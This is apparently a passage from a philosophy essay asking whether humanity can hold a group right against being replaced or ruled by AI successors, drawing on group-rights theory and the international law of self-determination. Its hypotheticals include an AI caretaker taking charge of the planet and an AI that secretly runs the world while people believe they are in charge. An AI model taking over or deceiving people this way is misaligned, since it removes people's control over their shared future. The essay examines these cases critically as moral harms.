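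Newman still thinks that groups must ultimately serve individuals. The legal theorist Miodrag Jovanović goes further and defends value-collectivism, the view that a group can have "inherent value" apart from anything it does for its members' well-being. Applied to humanity, this view would give the strongest objection to the caretaker case, because the objection would hold even if everyone were happy. It resembles Frick's belief in the final value of humanity, but adds that ignoring this value could wrong humanity as a group. It is also very hard to accept, because many people would doubt that anyone had grounds to complain about a change that made no individual's life worse in any way.

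Hartney defends the opposite view, value-individualism, which holds that only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value. He thinks this rules out moral group rights. But a value-individualist can still accept group rights if a right-holder can have a right for the sake of someone else. Raz, in *Rights and Politics*, points out that judges have rights which protect the interests of their office, and that these rights exist because the whole community benefits from them. He treats group rights the same way. The immediate reason for such a right is the group's interest, and the ultimate reason is that protecting this interest serves individuals.

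Jovanović also restricts collective rights to groups that exist before the law recognises them, such as nations and religious communities, and excludes companies and trade unions. Newman replies with the case of workers in an industry where the law forbids unions. They share an identity and aims, and they persuade a court to overturn the ban. If they then form a legally recognised union, it would be odd for them to lose their standing as a group because of that recognition. He adds that some groups may need the law's help to form, but may then be as real as any others.

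### Its right or their right

French, List, Pettit, Newman and Jovanović all treat the group itself as the single holder of the right. This is the corporate conception of group rights, and it fits a football club well. A club that wants to win has an interest in dropping a bad player, and he shares that interest as a member even though he personally wants to play. Adding up what each player wanted for himself would be a strange way to work out the club's interest.

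Sceptics think that this way of speaking refers to an entity that does not exist. Jan Narveson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that "only individuals can make decisions" or literally deliberate. James Graff writes that "fictitious entities have no rights". Carl Wellman argues that even organised groups lack the agency needed to hold rights. These critics can accept that it is useful for the law to treat a company as a person, but they hold that a useful fiction cannot have moral rights, any more than a character in a novel can.

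Other sceptics doubt that most groups have definite boundaries. An ethnic group blends into its neighbours and contains smaller groups that might claim rights of their own. Giving a right to one of these groups may therefore help create the group that supposedly already had it.

The court of three judges partly answers Narveson, since it can reach a verdict that none of the judges accepts. But if someone ignores that verdict, the court suffers no harm beyond any harm to the judges, the parties and the public. The charge that groups are fictions therefore weakens the claim that they have a well-being of their own more than the claim that they make decisions. Seymour (2025), in *Individual and Collective Rights*, defends the corporate conception and complains that moral individualism works as a religious principle in the arguments of Raz and of Peter Jones, the philosopher who drew the distinction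 between corporate and collective rights. Seymour can fairly ask individualists to defend their starting point, but it is easier to see how a person can suffer than how a nation can if none of its people do.

A defender of group rights can avoid this dispute by adopting the collective conception, on which the members of a group hold the right jointly and the only moral standing involved is their standing as individuals. Suppose two sisters own a boat together and neither may sell it alone. The power to sell belongs to both of them jointly, and accepting this does not require believing in a third being made up of the two sisters. The objection about fictitious entities therefore does not apply to a right of this kind. Even Narveson, who is inclined to deny that there are collective rights, says in *Collective Rights?* (1991) that his individualism allows for group rights in any reasonable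 sense.

On the collective conception, however, if all the members of a group jointly held a right against one of them, he would hold a right against himself, which makes no sense. *Group rights and shared interests* concludes that, on this conception, a group can have rights only against outsiders. This is awkward for a right against replacement, because the people who build AI successors are human. A defender could say that the duty falls on AI companies, which are not human beings, or that everyone else holds the right against the people responsible.

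Newman raises a different difficulty. If the right-holders are the current members, then each birth or death produces a new group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may make little practical difference as long as the members' interests stay much the same. That seems right for a language community over a few years. Over several centuries, though, the members might come to want something quite different, and a corporate right would survive the change more easily.

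### How small interests can add up

Raz also gave the most influential account of how members can hold a right together. In his book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he set three conditions, which in plain words are these:

1. Some interest of human beings is a good enough reason to put someone under a duty.
2. People have this interest as members of a group. It is an interest in a public good, meaning one that is available to all of them and that one member can use without leaving less for the rest. They have a right to the good because it serves this interest.
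3. No single member's interest would be enough to justify the duty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the conditions with a city whose heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. Suppose that a network of walkways would make them safe but cost £50 million, and that one person's greater safety would justify spending £500. The city then has no duty to build the network for one pedestrian, or for a thousand. If there are 200,000 pedestrians, their safety would justify spending £100 million, and the city may well have a duty to build it. Raz does not put prices on interests, but he holds that the number of people affects both whether a group has a right and how strong the right is.

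On this account, the pedestrians together have a right that none of them has alone. They have no committee or membership list, and most of them have never met. Raz's second condition seems to require that they belong to a group before they can share the relevant interest, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is unnecessary. If that is right, people can form a group just by sharing an interest, and the conditions for holding a right are far easier to meet than French or Preda would allow.

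The example suggests an answer to the problem that each person's share of control over the future is tiny. Eight billion small losses could together justify a duty even if no single loss could. A contractualist such as Scanlon would reject this step because it adds together different people's complaints. Several writers on group rights are also uneasy about it, because people often value rights for protecting an individual against the combined interests of a crowd, and here a crowd's combined interests produce the right. Anyone who defends humanity's right by adding up people's interests must also expect an opponent to include the interests of the beings who would gain from replacement.

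In *Group rights and shared interests*, Preda distinguishes two ways in which sharing an interest might strengthen the case for a duty. The first is that sharing makes the interest itself weightier. She finds this implausible, and compares a shared interest to an orchestra in which everyone plays the same note, which is louder than one instrument but is still only that note. The second is that the interest stays the same, but the duty is more worthwhile because it satisfies the interest many times over. This is more plausible, since it may be better to save many people from paralysis than to save one person's life. But she argues that we would then establish the duty first and only afterwards say that somebody has a right, which is awkward for interest theorists, who usually want rights to be the reason for duties.

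She also asks why the right should belong to the group. People who lift a heavy piece of furniture do it jointly because each person's effort is necessary. If cyclists held a right to a cycle path jointly in that sense, the right would vanish as soon as one of them moved away. She thinks it is simpler to say that each cyclist has an individual right to a fair share of the city's resources, and that the city can honour these rights by building a path once there are enough cyclists. Similarly, in a class action, many people's losses together may be necessary to prove that a company broke its duty, but each claimant has an individual right. James Griffin reaches a similar conclusion by going through the group rights that people commonly claim and arguing that they are either not rights or are individual rights.

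The objection about cyclists who move away is not decisive, because the right could belong to whoever shares the interest at the time and last while there are enough of them. Preda's fair-shares proposal is harder to answer for walkways and cycle paths, because each person benefits from them separately. The proposal works less well where there is nothing to share out. Each citizen can have an equal vote, but a vote is worth little unless the citizens are making a decision together.

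### Goods that people can only have together

Denise Réaume, a Canadian legal theorist, argues that nobody can enjoy some goods alone, and calls these participatory goods. A party is one example, because people's enjoyment of each other's company is what makes it good. Friendship and playing in an orchestra are others, and so perhaps is governing a country. Clean air is not a participatory good, because each person who breathes it benefits separately, so a factory that pollutes a town's air may violate each resident's individual right. Réaume claims that if anyone has a right to a participatory good, it must be a group. The right is mainly against outsiders, who must not prevent the activity and may have to help make it possible. She does not mean that the group may force reluctant members to join in.

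Morauta, in *Rights and Participatory Goods* (2005), replies that individuals can have rights to participatory goods too. In his example, Stephen, a trumpeter in a jazz trio, would rather miss the evening's session because he is tired and would have to play a borrowed trumpet. He plays only because he has obligations to the other two members and to his record label, yet the improvisation goes as well as ever. Another member could surely have had a right that Stephen play. If so, an individual can have a right that a joint activity take place.

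Few people have such a strong right over others, but Morauta thinks that everyone has weaker, conditional rights. A right to marry, for example, entitles you to marry if somebody else agrees, but it does not oblige anyone to marry you. Similarly, each person can have a right to speak a language with others if those others choose to speak it too. This helps the reductionist, who can say that each human being has a right to take part in directing the future if enough others want to. An AI caretaker that kept people from doing so would then violate billions of individual rights, and the reductionist would not need to mention a right of humanity.

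Conditional rights leave a gap, however. Suppose AI companions gradually make people so absorbed in private life that hardly anyone wants to take part in politics. The few who still do cannot complain that their conditional right has been violated, because it applies only when enough others are willing to join them. A group right against outsiders could cover this case, just as a linguistic minority might complain that its neighbours had made its language impossible to keep up, even if they never stopped anyone from speaking it.

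The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers another reply to Morauta. Suppose only one citizen had a right that his nation govern itself. The others would then govern themselves only because he was entitled to it, so he would have a right over their lives that they lacked. This is possible in theory but objectionable, because the citizens are equals. On this reply, they hold the right to self-government together partly because self-government is a participatory good, and partly because no one has a better claim to it than anyone else.

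Preda is not persuaded that participatory goods yield joint rights either. She points out that outsiders cannot supply the participation, since only members can speak the language or play in the orchestra. Outsiders can supply money and schools or leave people alone, and individuals can have rights to all of these. She allows one possible exception, when outsiders interfere with a joint activity in which all the group's members already take part. She therefore thinks that defenders of group rights should normally base them either on an interest of the group's own or on the group's ability to make decisions. She prefers the second basis because it does not require believing that a group has a well-being separate from that of its members.

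Except for the outright sceptics, these writers all accept that some groups hold rights as groups, but they set very different conditions.

| Account | What a group needs | Whose right it is | A group that could qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Decision procedures, defined roles and standards of conduct for members | The group's | A business corporation |
| List and Pettit | Beliefs, goals, the ability to act on them, and the ability to take on and honour obligations | The group's, if its having the right benefits individuals | A state |
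| Preda | A coherent procedure for making decisions | The group's | An association that votes |
| Newman | Shared values, a structure that defines membership, and a sufficiently important interest of its own | The group's, if it ultimately serves individuals | A hockey team |
| Jovanović | Existence before the law recognises it, and value apart from its members' well-being | The group's | An ethnic minority |
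| Raz | A shared interest in a public good that justifies a duty only when many people have it | The members', jointly | A city's pedestrians, if a shared interest is enough to make them a group |
| Réaume | A sufficiently important good that members can enjoy only by taking part in it together | The group's | A religious community |

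## Whether humanity is the kind of group that can hold a right

Humanity fails the strictest of these tests because it has no constitution, officers or votes. French would class it with the bus queue, and Preda would say it has no rights as a group. The United Nations General Assembly passes resolutions, but these are votes of governments, some of them unelected. A badly organised group can still be an agent, as many states are, but humanity has no organisation of its own.

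### Whether humanity could learn to decide

Humanity might pass the test later. *The Claims of Animals and the Needs of Strangers*, a paper on Kant's theory of rights, proposes a status between having a collective will and lacking one. It accepts that humanity cannot yet act as a group, but holds that a collective body can exist "provisionally" if people are already committed to it. The argument starts from property. If I claim a field as mine, I claim that everyone else, even on other continents, must keep off it. Unless I mean to rely on force, I need a body that could settle disputes on everybody's behalf. Kant thought that neighbours who make such claims have a duty to form a state. Because the Earth is round and people can cross its seas and deserts, all human beings are neighbours, so anyone who claims a right is committed to an organised humanity.

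The paper uses this argument to show that humanity has duties to people in need and to animals. A right against replacement requires humanity to hold rights as well, and Kant's theory gives it one. He thought that people could own parts of the Earth only if humanity in general rightfully possessed the whole, and whoever rightfully possesses a territory may decide what happens there. An AI that took charge of the planet would therefore take something that belongs to humanity. However, people could be committed to a body that enforces everyone's rights without being committed to one with the much greater power to decide where civilisation goes. Kant also bases common possession on each person's right to be wherever "nature or chance" has placed them. If AI successors were persons, they could claim the same right, since they did not choose where they were placed either.

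A provisional agent still can't do what the will theory requires, which is to release an AI developer from a duty or hold the developer to it. A will theorist might conclude that humanity will have the right once it has organised itself. But then a company could avoid wronging humanity by handing the world to AI before anyone had set up a world assembly, and it would have a motive to obstruct the assembly. The law barred Newman's workers from forming a union. They seem to have had a complaint as a group even then, but the will theory can recognise only their complaints as individuals.

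An organised humanity would also be able to give the right away, because an assembly that spoke for it could consent to its replacement.

### Speaking for those who cannot speak

Perhaps humanity needs only a representative to hold rights, just as parents can choose on a baby's behalf. The Maltese philosopher Serracino Inglott takes this view in *The Subjects of Human Rights*. He holds that nothing can have rights unless it can exercise them, and he draws on Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* that a multitude becomes one person when a single person or an assembly represents it. In his view, if everyone agreed that the UN General Assembly represented humanity, humanity would count as a person that could hold rights.

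A baby's guardian does not need everyone's agreement. In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg (1974) explains why the baby's agreement is unnecessary too. Some representatives only pass on instructions, but others, such as trustees and lawyers, use their own judgement, and their clients may leave everything to them. Courts appoint lawyers even for defendants who don't want one. So humanity's inability to give instructions does not prevent someone from representing it.

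Feinberg adds the harder condition that a being can be represented only if it has interests, because otherwise there is nobody for whose sake the representative acts. The people who look after the Taj Mahal are its custodians, since the building has no good of its own. A baby's guardian is a representative, because the baby can feel pain and is quickly acquiring wants. Appointing a spokesperson for humanity would not settle whether she was a representative or a custodian.

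One could reply that humanity, like a baby, has a will that is still developing. Feinberg warns that almost anything is potentially something else. Orange powder is potentially orange juice, but it is also potentially a building block if someone adds cement. He suggests that calling it a potential building block is misleading because the cement contributes most of what makes the block. A baby normally becomes an agent if people feed it and look after it, whereas humanity would need institutions that nobody has yet designed, although it counts in humanity's favour that its own members would supply them.

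### What a species could want

"Humanity" can mean the species *Homo sapiens*, all the people now alive, or humankind across the generations. On the corporate conception, humanity can hold a right only if at least one of these has interests of its own.

Feinberg argues that a species cannot hold rights because it has no interests, even though its individual members, such as elephants, may have them. On his account, interests are made up of desires and aims, and to desire something, a creature needs at least rudimentary beliefs about it, for example that it is food. A species has no beliefs and therefore no desires. He accepts that people have a duty to protect endangered species, but thinks they owe it to future human beings. Feinberg thinks companies and states are no exception to the requirement of beliefs and desires, because they have charters and officers, and one can analyse their interests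 into those of their members without supposing that there is a "superperson" as well.

Feinberg applied this reasoning to a version of the childless case in which the whole world converts to an ascetic religion that demands sexual abstinence, and everyone agrees to have no more children. He thinks that future generations have rights against us now, but only if they will exist. Similarly, an unborn child's right to an inheritance lapses if the child dies before birth. In the ascetic world, there will be no later people whose interests anyone could have harmed. Feinberg concludes that the end of the species would be a "deeply moving tragedy" but would violate nobody's rights.

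Some environmental philosophers think that he is wrong about species. Johnson (1983), in *Humanity, Holism, and Environmental Ethics*, describes the human race as an ongoing entity whose interests are more than the sum of individual people's interests. Johnson (2003), in *Future Generations and Contemporary Ethics*, argues that ethics needs such an entity. Almost everything people do changes who will be born later. A couple who stay up to watch a film may conceive a different child than they otherwise would have, and within a few years such differences spread through the whole population. What we do now therefore cannot make anyone in a distant generation worse off, since that person would not otherwise have existed. Johnson rejects the conclusion that we may treat the future however we like, and proposes that humanity itself, which already exists, is a proper object of moral concern.

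Johnson then argues that a species is more like an organism than a collection, because it can evolve, split in two or die out, which a collection cannot do. He adds that a living thing is best understood as a process that maintains itself while its materials change, and that a species is such a process. Rolston (1981), in *The River of Life*, compares life to a current that keeps flowing against the general drift towards disorder, though he admits that the image is more poetry than philosophy. Johnson holds that any such process, conscious or not, has an interest in whatever keeps it working well. People have interests of this kind too, since a man who has never heard of his pancreas still has an interest in its working.

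Sandler and Crane (2006), in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, accept that a species is an individual thing but point out that a pretzel is too. The argument must therefore depend on the species being alive, and they think it is alive only in a weak sense. Its parts are much less integrated than an organism's, and no fixed set of genes limits what it can become. In the example of the man and his pancreas, the man's unconscious interests count because he already matters morally, whereas whether a species matters is the point in dispute. They add that the argument would give stinging nettles and *E. coli* the same standing as humanity.

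Sandler and Crane's most useful question is what interests a species would have. A species does well if it lasts, has many members and adapts to change, so they take these to be its only plausible interests. None of these interests requires individual members to flourish. Wolves run in packs, but the species *Canis lupus* does not, and what is good for a wolf may not be good for the species.

This list is a very poor basis for a right against replacement. By its standards, an AI caretaker that raised the human population to a hundred billion, settled it on several planets and protected its genetic diversity would serve the species better than people ever have. The childless case would certainly set the species back, but every couple that stops at one child also sets it back a little, and few people would say that such couples wrong humanity. Johnson's longer list includes a species' interest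 in fulfilling its nature in its individual members. If governing themselves is part of human nature, a caretaker would frustrate that interest. Sandler and Crane reply that this confuses the good of the species with the good of its members. I find the reply convincing, and if the members' good is what matters, we no longer need to attribute an interest to the species.

### Humankind across the generations

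The people now alive are no better suited to a corporate right. They are what Newman calls a set, and each birth, of which there are several a second, makes it a different set. Humankind across the generations is a more promising candidate, because it would remain the same group as people came and went.

People already think about nations in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of the Kurds, who have no state, and the Poles, who lacked independence for long periods. When a nation claims its historic territory, people usually take the claim to belong to one lasting nation rather than to pass from each generation to the next. The encyclopedia adds that whether a group has such an identity depends partly on how we see it. Humankind could perhaps acquire one if enough people saw it as a single community with a long history.

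Serracino Inglott thinks that humanity already has rights as a group. He argues that human beings, unlike matches in a box, could not each exist without the others. They belong to one species, and they could discover very little without the knowledge that earlier generations passed on. He concludes that humanity, including its ancestors and successors, is an organic whole with rights of its own, for example in the health of the human genetic system.

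He is right that people depend heavily on those who came before them, but this does not show that there is a being beyond those individual people that can fare well or badly. I owe my language to millions of dead strangers without being part of something that could suffer. Inherited knowledge is also an awkward basis for a right against AI successors, because they will have inherited it too.

A slow decline might be better evidence. Suppose each generation understands slightly less science and history than its parents did, but is perfectly content. After a thousand years, nobody can read the old books. If Johnson is right about births, nobody alive at the end would have been better off without the decline. Many people would still say that things had gone badly for humanity. A sceptic can answer that this only means that history went badly, which might be true without history having gone badly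 *for* anyone. I don't know of an argument that would settle the matter. A corporate right of humankind is therefore possible, but it rests on an interest that a reasonable person could refuse to recognise.

### A future that people share

Raz's account avoids this dispute because it requires only that human beings have interests. As a right of humanity, a right not to be killed meets his three conditions less well than a right to direct the future does.

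An interest in staying alive is important enough to put others under a duty, so a right not to be killed meets the first condition. It fails the second because being left alive is not a public good, since a killer can spare one person and shoot the next. It also fails the third, which requires that no single person's interest be enough to justify the duty. One woman's interest in living is enough to forbid everyone else to kill her, and it would still be enough if she were the last human on Earth. On Raz's account, the killing case therefore violates individual rights but no collective one.

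Humanity might hold a collective right to protection from being killed. Like the city's walkways, a worldwide system for detecting dangerous AI would protect everyone at once, and it would cost far more than one person's safety could justify.

Another candidate is a right to a common future that human beings direct for themselves. Whether anyone's interest in such a future is important enough to meet the first condition depends on why self-government matters. If the interest is important enough, the right also seems to meet the third condition. If only one woman minded being ruled by an AI caretaker and everyone else would benefit from it, her interest in a self-governing humanity could hardly oblige eight billion people to do without it.

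However, the third condition creates a problem for defenders of the right, who may also want to say that a ruler nobody can remove wrongs each of its subjects individually. Strengthening that complaint weakens the case for a collective right, because if one person's complaint is enough on its own to forbid the caretaker, then a single person's interest is sufficient and there is no collective right.

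Defenders can reply by asking what would satisfy each complaint. If the caretaker gave the woman an island and never interfered with it, she would have no ruler to complain about. But this would not give her a humanity that directs its own future, because nobody can have that alone. If the two complaints need different remedies, they are probably distinct.

The second condition is that the good be public. People can share a world whose course human beings settle among themselves, since one person's living in it leaves no less of it for her neighbour. Influence over that course is not a public good, because each new voter leaves slightly less of it for the others. But such a world is a good for everyone only if everyone has some part in settling its course. If twelve executives decided the future of civilisation, human beings would still be directing it, but for everyone else this would be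 little better than an AI caretaker. The shared good therefore requires institutions in which everyone has a say, and humanity has hardly any that cover the whole world.

Such institutions must also have something to decide together. Countries can run their schools differently without much affecting each other. But if one country builds AI successors that can take over the world, every country has to live with the result. Choices like this give humanity a common future in a stronger sense than it had when most peoples had never heard of each other.

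The only joint right that Preda might allow in *Group rights and shared interests* is a right against interference with a shared activity, and it would cover only people already engaged in that activity. Most people have never taken part in directing humanity's future, so on her view an AI caretaker would have little to interfere with. This is a good reply to the claim that the caretaker would interrupt human self-government. It is less convincing if the caretaker makes self-government permanently impossible, like an adult who makes sure a child can never run its own life.

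Some people would not care about losing a self-directed future, and it is unclear whether Raz's test requires them to care. Raz states his conditions in terms of people's interests, which he understands as aspects of their well-being, and these can differ from what people want. A child has an interest in being vaccinated even if she doesn't want to be. Similarly, people who find politics boring might still have an interest in governing themselves.

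Feinberg ties interests more closely to wants, but he thinks people can suffer a loss without noticing it. If someone spreads lies about you among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country, you are worse off even if you never find out, because you want a good reputation. Similarly, an AI that secretly ran the world while people believed they were in charge would harm everyone who wanted to be in charge. On Feinberg's view, it would not harm their great-grandchildren in this respect if they grew up without that wish.

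On either view, the common future can exist only if some people value it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that certain shared goods are good only if people take part willingly. If nobody wanted to help decide where civilisation was going, parliaments might continue to meet, but it would be hard to say that humanity was directing its future. Enough people must therefore be willing to take part, though not everyone has to value the common future. Democracies survive even though many citizens never vote, and humanity could presumably manage with a similar proportion of people who don't take part.

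### Whether humanity has enough solidarity

Some philosophers think a group needs more than a shared interest to hold a right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marlies Galenkamp requires strong solidarity among the members, and Michael McDonald requires a shared understanding that they have obligations to each other. Humanity does not look like a close community, since far fewer people have died for the species than for their country or religion.

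Humanity may be able to meet McDonald's requirement. Anyone who believes in human rights believes that people owe something to strangers simply because they are human, and this is roughly the understanding he has in mind. Not everyone shares it, and governments that profess it often ignore it. Larry May and Paul Sheehy require less. They think a group matters morally because its members' relations with each other give them common interests and needs. By this standard, humanity today may be more of a group than many nations were in 1800, since a new virus can now reach every continent within weeks.

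Galenkamp's requirement of solidarity is harder to meet. Groups often become more united when they face outsiders, and humanity has never met an outsider that could rule it, so the arrival of AI successors might produce solidarity, though perhaps too late. A better reply is that a jointly held right does not need solidarity. Pedestrians can have a right to safe walkways even if they dislike each other. But this reply works only for the collective conception. Anyone who regards humanity as a single right-holder has to explain what unites it, and without a government or a common loyalty, there is little besides biology.

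### A right that changes hands

Newman objects that the holders of a joint right change with every birth and death, and this objection matters more over longer periods. By 2150 almost everyone who holds humanity's right today will be dead, so it is fair to ask whether anyone will still hold it.

Later generations can acquire the right themselves by being alive and having the same interest, so they do not have to inherit it. Feinberg argues that although we don't know who will be alive in five hundred years, we do know that they will have interests that our actions affect. He compares them to shadowy figures in the distance. We must not throw bombs at them, even though we cannot tell who they are or how many there are. If later generations will have a right to direct their own future, an irreversible handover today could wrong them before they are born.

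Johnson's point about births complicates this. A handover would change which couples met and when they had children, so a woman born under the caretaker in 2300 would owe her existence to it. She would probably also have a pleasant life, so it is hard to say that the handover made her worse off. But people can have a complaint about an arrangement to which they owe their existence. Slavery wrongs a child born into it even if her parents met only because a trader sold them both to the same estate. A kind caretaker's subjects would have much less to complain about, but owing their existence to the handover would not commit them to accepting it.

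A succession of joint holders can thus have a continuing right in the caretaker case, and after a referendum, as long as each generation has the interest that supports the right. The idea of a succession does not help in the childless case, where the last holders have freely chosen to have no successors of their own. Their choice could have wronged humanity only if humanity is distinct from all of them, as Johnson's living species would be.

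### Who belongs to humanity

The objection about unclear boundaries is currently weaker against humanity than against any nation, because no other living species is similar enough to humans to cause doubt about who belongs. That could change if there are future beings that some people count as human and others do not.

Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, observes that people who write about threats to "us" rarely say who we are. The philosopher Toby Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent we give rise to. Greaves thinks that our descendants evolving into a different species would not in itself be a cause for concern. Both allow humanity to outlast *Homo sapiens*, but they don't explain in these remarks which successors should count.

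Sauchelli approaches the question through theories of what a person is. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, while on the psychological approach each of us is a mind that could in principle be separated from its organism. Many people would say that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would move with it, which supports the psychological approach.

Sauchelli considers a broader form of animalism that also includes species suitably related to our own, such as evolved descendants who still understand our culture. Some supporters of the psychological approach think that minds like ours need living tissue. Others are functionalists, who think that a mind depends on what its parts do and not on what they are made of. The table applies these views to beings that might one day claim to be some of us.

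| Candidate | Broader animalism | Minds need living tissue | Functionalism about minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with heavily edited genes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An evolved species that keeps human culture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People who have replaced everything but their brains with machinery | No | Yes | Yes |
| People who have uploaded their minds to computers | No | No | Yes, if enough of their mental life continues |
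| AI systems | No | No, unless they are partly biological | Possibly, if their minds have what makes us who we are |

Each view has an implication that is hard to accept. A broad animalist has to say that humanity would die out if everyone replaced their failing bodies with machinery to survive an environmental disaster, even if they all woke up the next day remembering their names. A functionalist may have to accept some AI systems as members of humanity, or what Sauchelli calls exceptionally gifted brethren. Sauchelli doubts that digital systems can have the right kind of consciousness, and therefore doubts that any present AI is one of us.

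These theories can't fully settle who shares in a group right, because being the same kind of thing as the members isn't enough to make someone a member, and ties to the group matter too. A mind on a distant planet might be very like a human mind, but it would have no claim to help direct humanity's future if it had never had anything to do with us. Suppose that a schoolteacher in Lisbon uploads her mind to a computer, and the upload remembers her pupils, worries about her children and wants to pay her debts. If animalism is true, the schoolteacher is dead and the upload is someone new. But the upload's close ties to other people would give it a strong case for membership, whatever the correct theory of persons is. People with heavily edited genes would have an even stronger case, since they would have been born into human families.

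Moravec and Sutton think of AI successors as humanity's descendants. Humans do build these systems and train them largely on human writing. But children belong to a family mainly because their parents raise them as members of it, and they do not normally take over the family home by forcing everyone else out. An AI that developed among people and took its place beside them would have a better claim to be a descendant than one that took over.

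If AI successors counted as members of humanity, humanity's right might no longer protect anyone against them. A jointly held right binds only outsiders, so humanity as a whole would have no such right against its AI members. The other members could still hold a right against a minority that seized control, just as they could against the twelve executives. But AI systems are easy to copy, so that minority might soon become a majority.

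Defenders of the right therefore need to say that nobody becomes a member merely by being made. Clubs and nations usually decide whom to admit, and humanity could claim the same authority over new kinds of being. Some cases will be hard, such as the schoolteacher's upload, but a system that a company finished training last week is clearly not yet a member. The larger problem is that humanity does not yet have a way to decide whom to admit.

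## Self-determination of peoples in international law

International law already recognises a group right that resembles a right to direct the future. The right of self-determination lets a people decide its own political status and how its society develops. States have written this right into treaties, courts have applied it, and colonies relied on it to become independent. The right belongs to peoples, and the law does not treat humanity as a people. Still, it is the best evidence of what a group's right to run its own affairs can require, even of a ruler who claims to govern well.

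### From principle to right

The UN Charter of 1945 mentions self-determination only briefly. Under Article 1(2), one of the UN's purposes is to promote friendly relations between countries, based on the "equal rights and self-determination of peoples". The Charter does not define a people, and several of the states that signed it ruled large empires. Under the Charter, these states had to treat the well-being of their colonial subjects as a "sacred trust", but they could hope to keep ruling them for generations.

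In December 1960 the General Assembly went much further with Resolution 1514, a declaration on colonial independence. Forty-three African and Asian countries sponsored the text, and it passed by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, according to the UN yearbook chapter *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*. The UN General Assembly (1960) declared that all peoples have the right to self-determination, by which they "freely determine their political status" and pursue their own economic, social and cultural development. Colonial states were to transfer all powers to the peoples they ruled, without conditions.

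The third paragraph of the resolution rejects the usual defence of colonial rule, that the subjects were not yet ready to govern themselves. The 1919 Covenant of the League of Nations had referred to peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves". The Assembly declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

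A day later, Resolution 1541 provided that a colony could achieve self-government by becoming independent, associating freely with an independent state, or integrating with one. A people that chooses association can later change its mind. The Cook Islands, for example, have governed themselves in association with New Zealand since 1965 and may end the arrangement. Because integration is harder to undo, the resolution sets stricter conditions for it. The inhabitants must choose it by a vote of all adults, with full knowledge of the change in their status, and they must join the larger state as equals.

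Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations, whereas treaties bind the states that join them. In 1966 self-determination became part of two major treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and its companion on economic, social and cultural rights. Both treaties open with the same article, which repeats the 1960 definition almost word for word. Resolution 2625, a 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states, added that a people may choose "any other political status" besides the three on the earlier list. It also gave every state a duty to respect the right, but protected the borders of states whose governments represent all their people without discrimination.

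The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) applies self-determination to peoples who live inside states that others founded around them. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four later endorsed it. Its best-known requirement is free, prior and informed consent. Consent is free if nobody pressures the people into it, prior if they give it before the measure begins, and informed if they know what the measure involves. The Declaration forbids governments to relocate indigenous peoples without such consent. But before passing a law that affects them, a government must consult them in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, and lawyers disagree about whether this lets a people veto the law.

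### Self-government inside a state and outside it

Most peoples do not have a state of their own, and international law does not entitle them to one. The leading explanation is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998). Quebec's voters had rejected sovereignty by about one percentage point in 1995, and the Canadian government then asked the court whether the province could leave without the rest of the country's agreement. The court ruled that it could not, under either Canadian or international law.

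The judges distinguished two forms of self-determination. Internal self-determination is a people's pursuit of its own development within an existing state, which normally satisfies the right. External self-determination means choosing a status in relation to other states, which can include independence. In their view, a people may claim external self-determination if it is a colony or suffers foreign domination, such as military occupation, and perhaps also if its own state denies it any meaningful part in government. Quebecers met none of these conditions. For almost forty of the previous fifty years, the prime minister of Canada had been a Quebecer.

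The court did not decide whether Quebecers were a people, and admitted that the word's precise meaning was "somewhat uncertain". But it held that a people may make up just part of a state's population, since otherwise the right would add little to the protection that states already have.

The Supreme Court of Canada also held that a referendum would have no legal effect by itself, however large the majority. If a clear majority of Quebecers voted to secede in answer to a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate. Quebec's majority and Canada's majority would both be legitimate, neither could dictate to the other, and the talks would have to address minority rights.

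### What the International Court of Justice has held

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has addressed self-determination in several cases, mostly through advisory opinions to UN bodies. These opinions do not bind states, but governments and lawyers treat them as weighty statements of the law.

Western Sahara was a Spanish colony that Morocco and Mauritania both claimed. In the International Court of Justice's 1975 *Advisory Opinion on Western Sahara*, the judges found that neither country had historical ties to the territory that could override its people's right to self-determination, which they defined as "the need to pay regard to the freely expressed will of peoples". They accepted that the General Assembly had sometimes skipped a vote, either because the population was not a people or because special circumstances made consulting it totally unnecessary. Neither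 reason applied here, yet the referendum that the Assembly first requested in 1966 had still not taken place fifty years later.

The *Case Concerning East Timor* (1995) concerned who may enforce the right to self-determination. Indonesia had invaded East Timor in 1975, and in 1989 Australia made a treaty with Indonesia about the resources of the nearby seabed. Portugal, the former colonial power, sued Australia in the International Court of Justice. The Court called it "irreproachable" to say that self-determination creates obligations *erga omnes*, or owed to all, which means that every state has a legal interest in whether others respect them. But by 14 votes to 2 it declined to rule, because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not accepted its jurisdiction. In a separate opinion, Judge Vereshchetin gave a further reason, that nobody had given the Court evidence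 of the views of the East Timorese, who later voted for independence in 1999.

The Chagos case tested whether ministers under colonial rule could consent on behalf of their people. In 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, Britain separated the Chagos Islands from the colony with the agreement of Mauritian ministers. It later removed the islanders to make room for an American military base. In its opinion, the International Court of Justice (2019) required the people's "free and genuine will", and found that an agreement made by ministers under British authority did not meet this standard. By 13 votes to 1, it concluded that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius.

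The International Court of Justice gives the most detailed account of the right in its *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024*, on the Palestinian territory that Israel has occupied since 1967. The Court listed four elements of the right relevant to the case: the integrity of a people's territory, protection against acts aimed at dispersing the people, control of its natural resources, and the freedom to determine its political status and development. It found that Israel had obstructed all four. By 11 votes to 4, it held that Israel's continued presence in the territory was unlawful.

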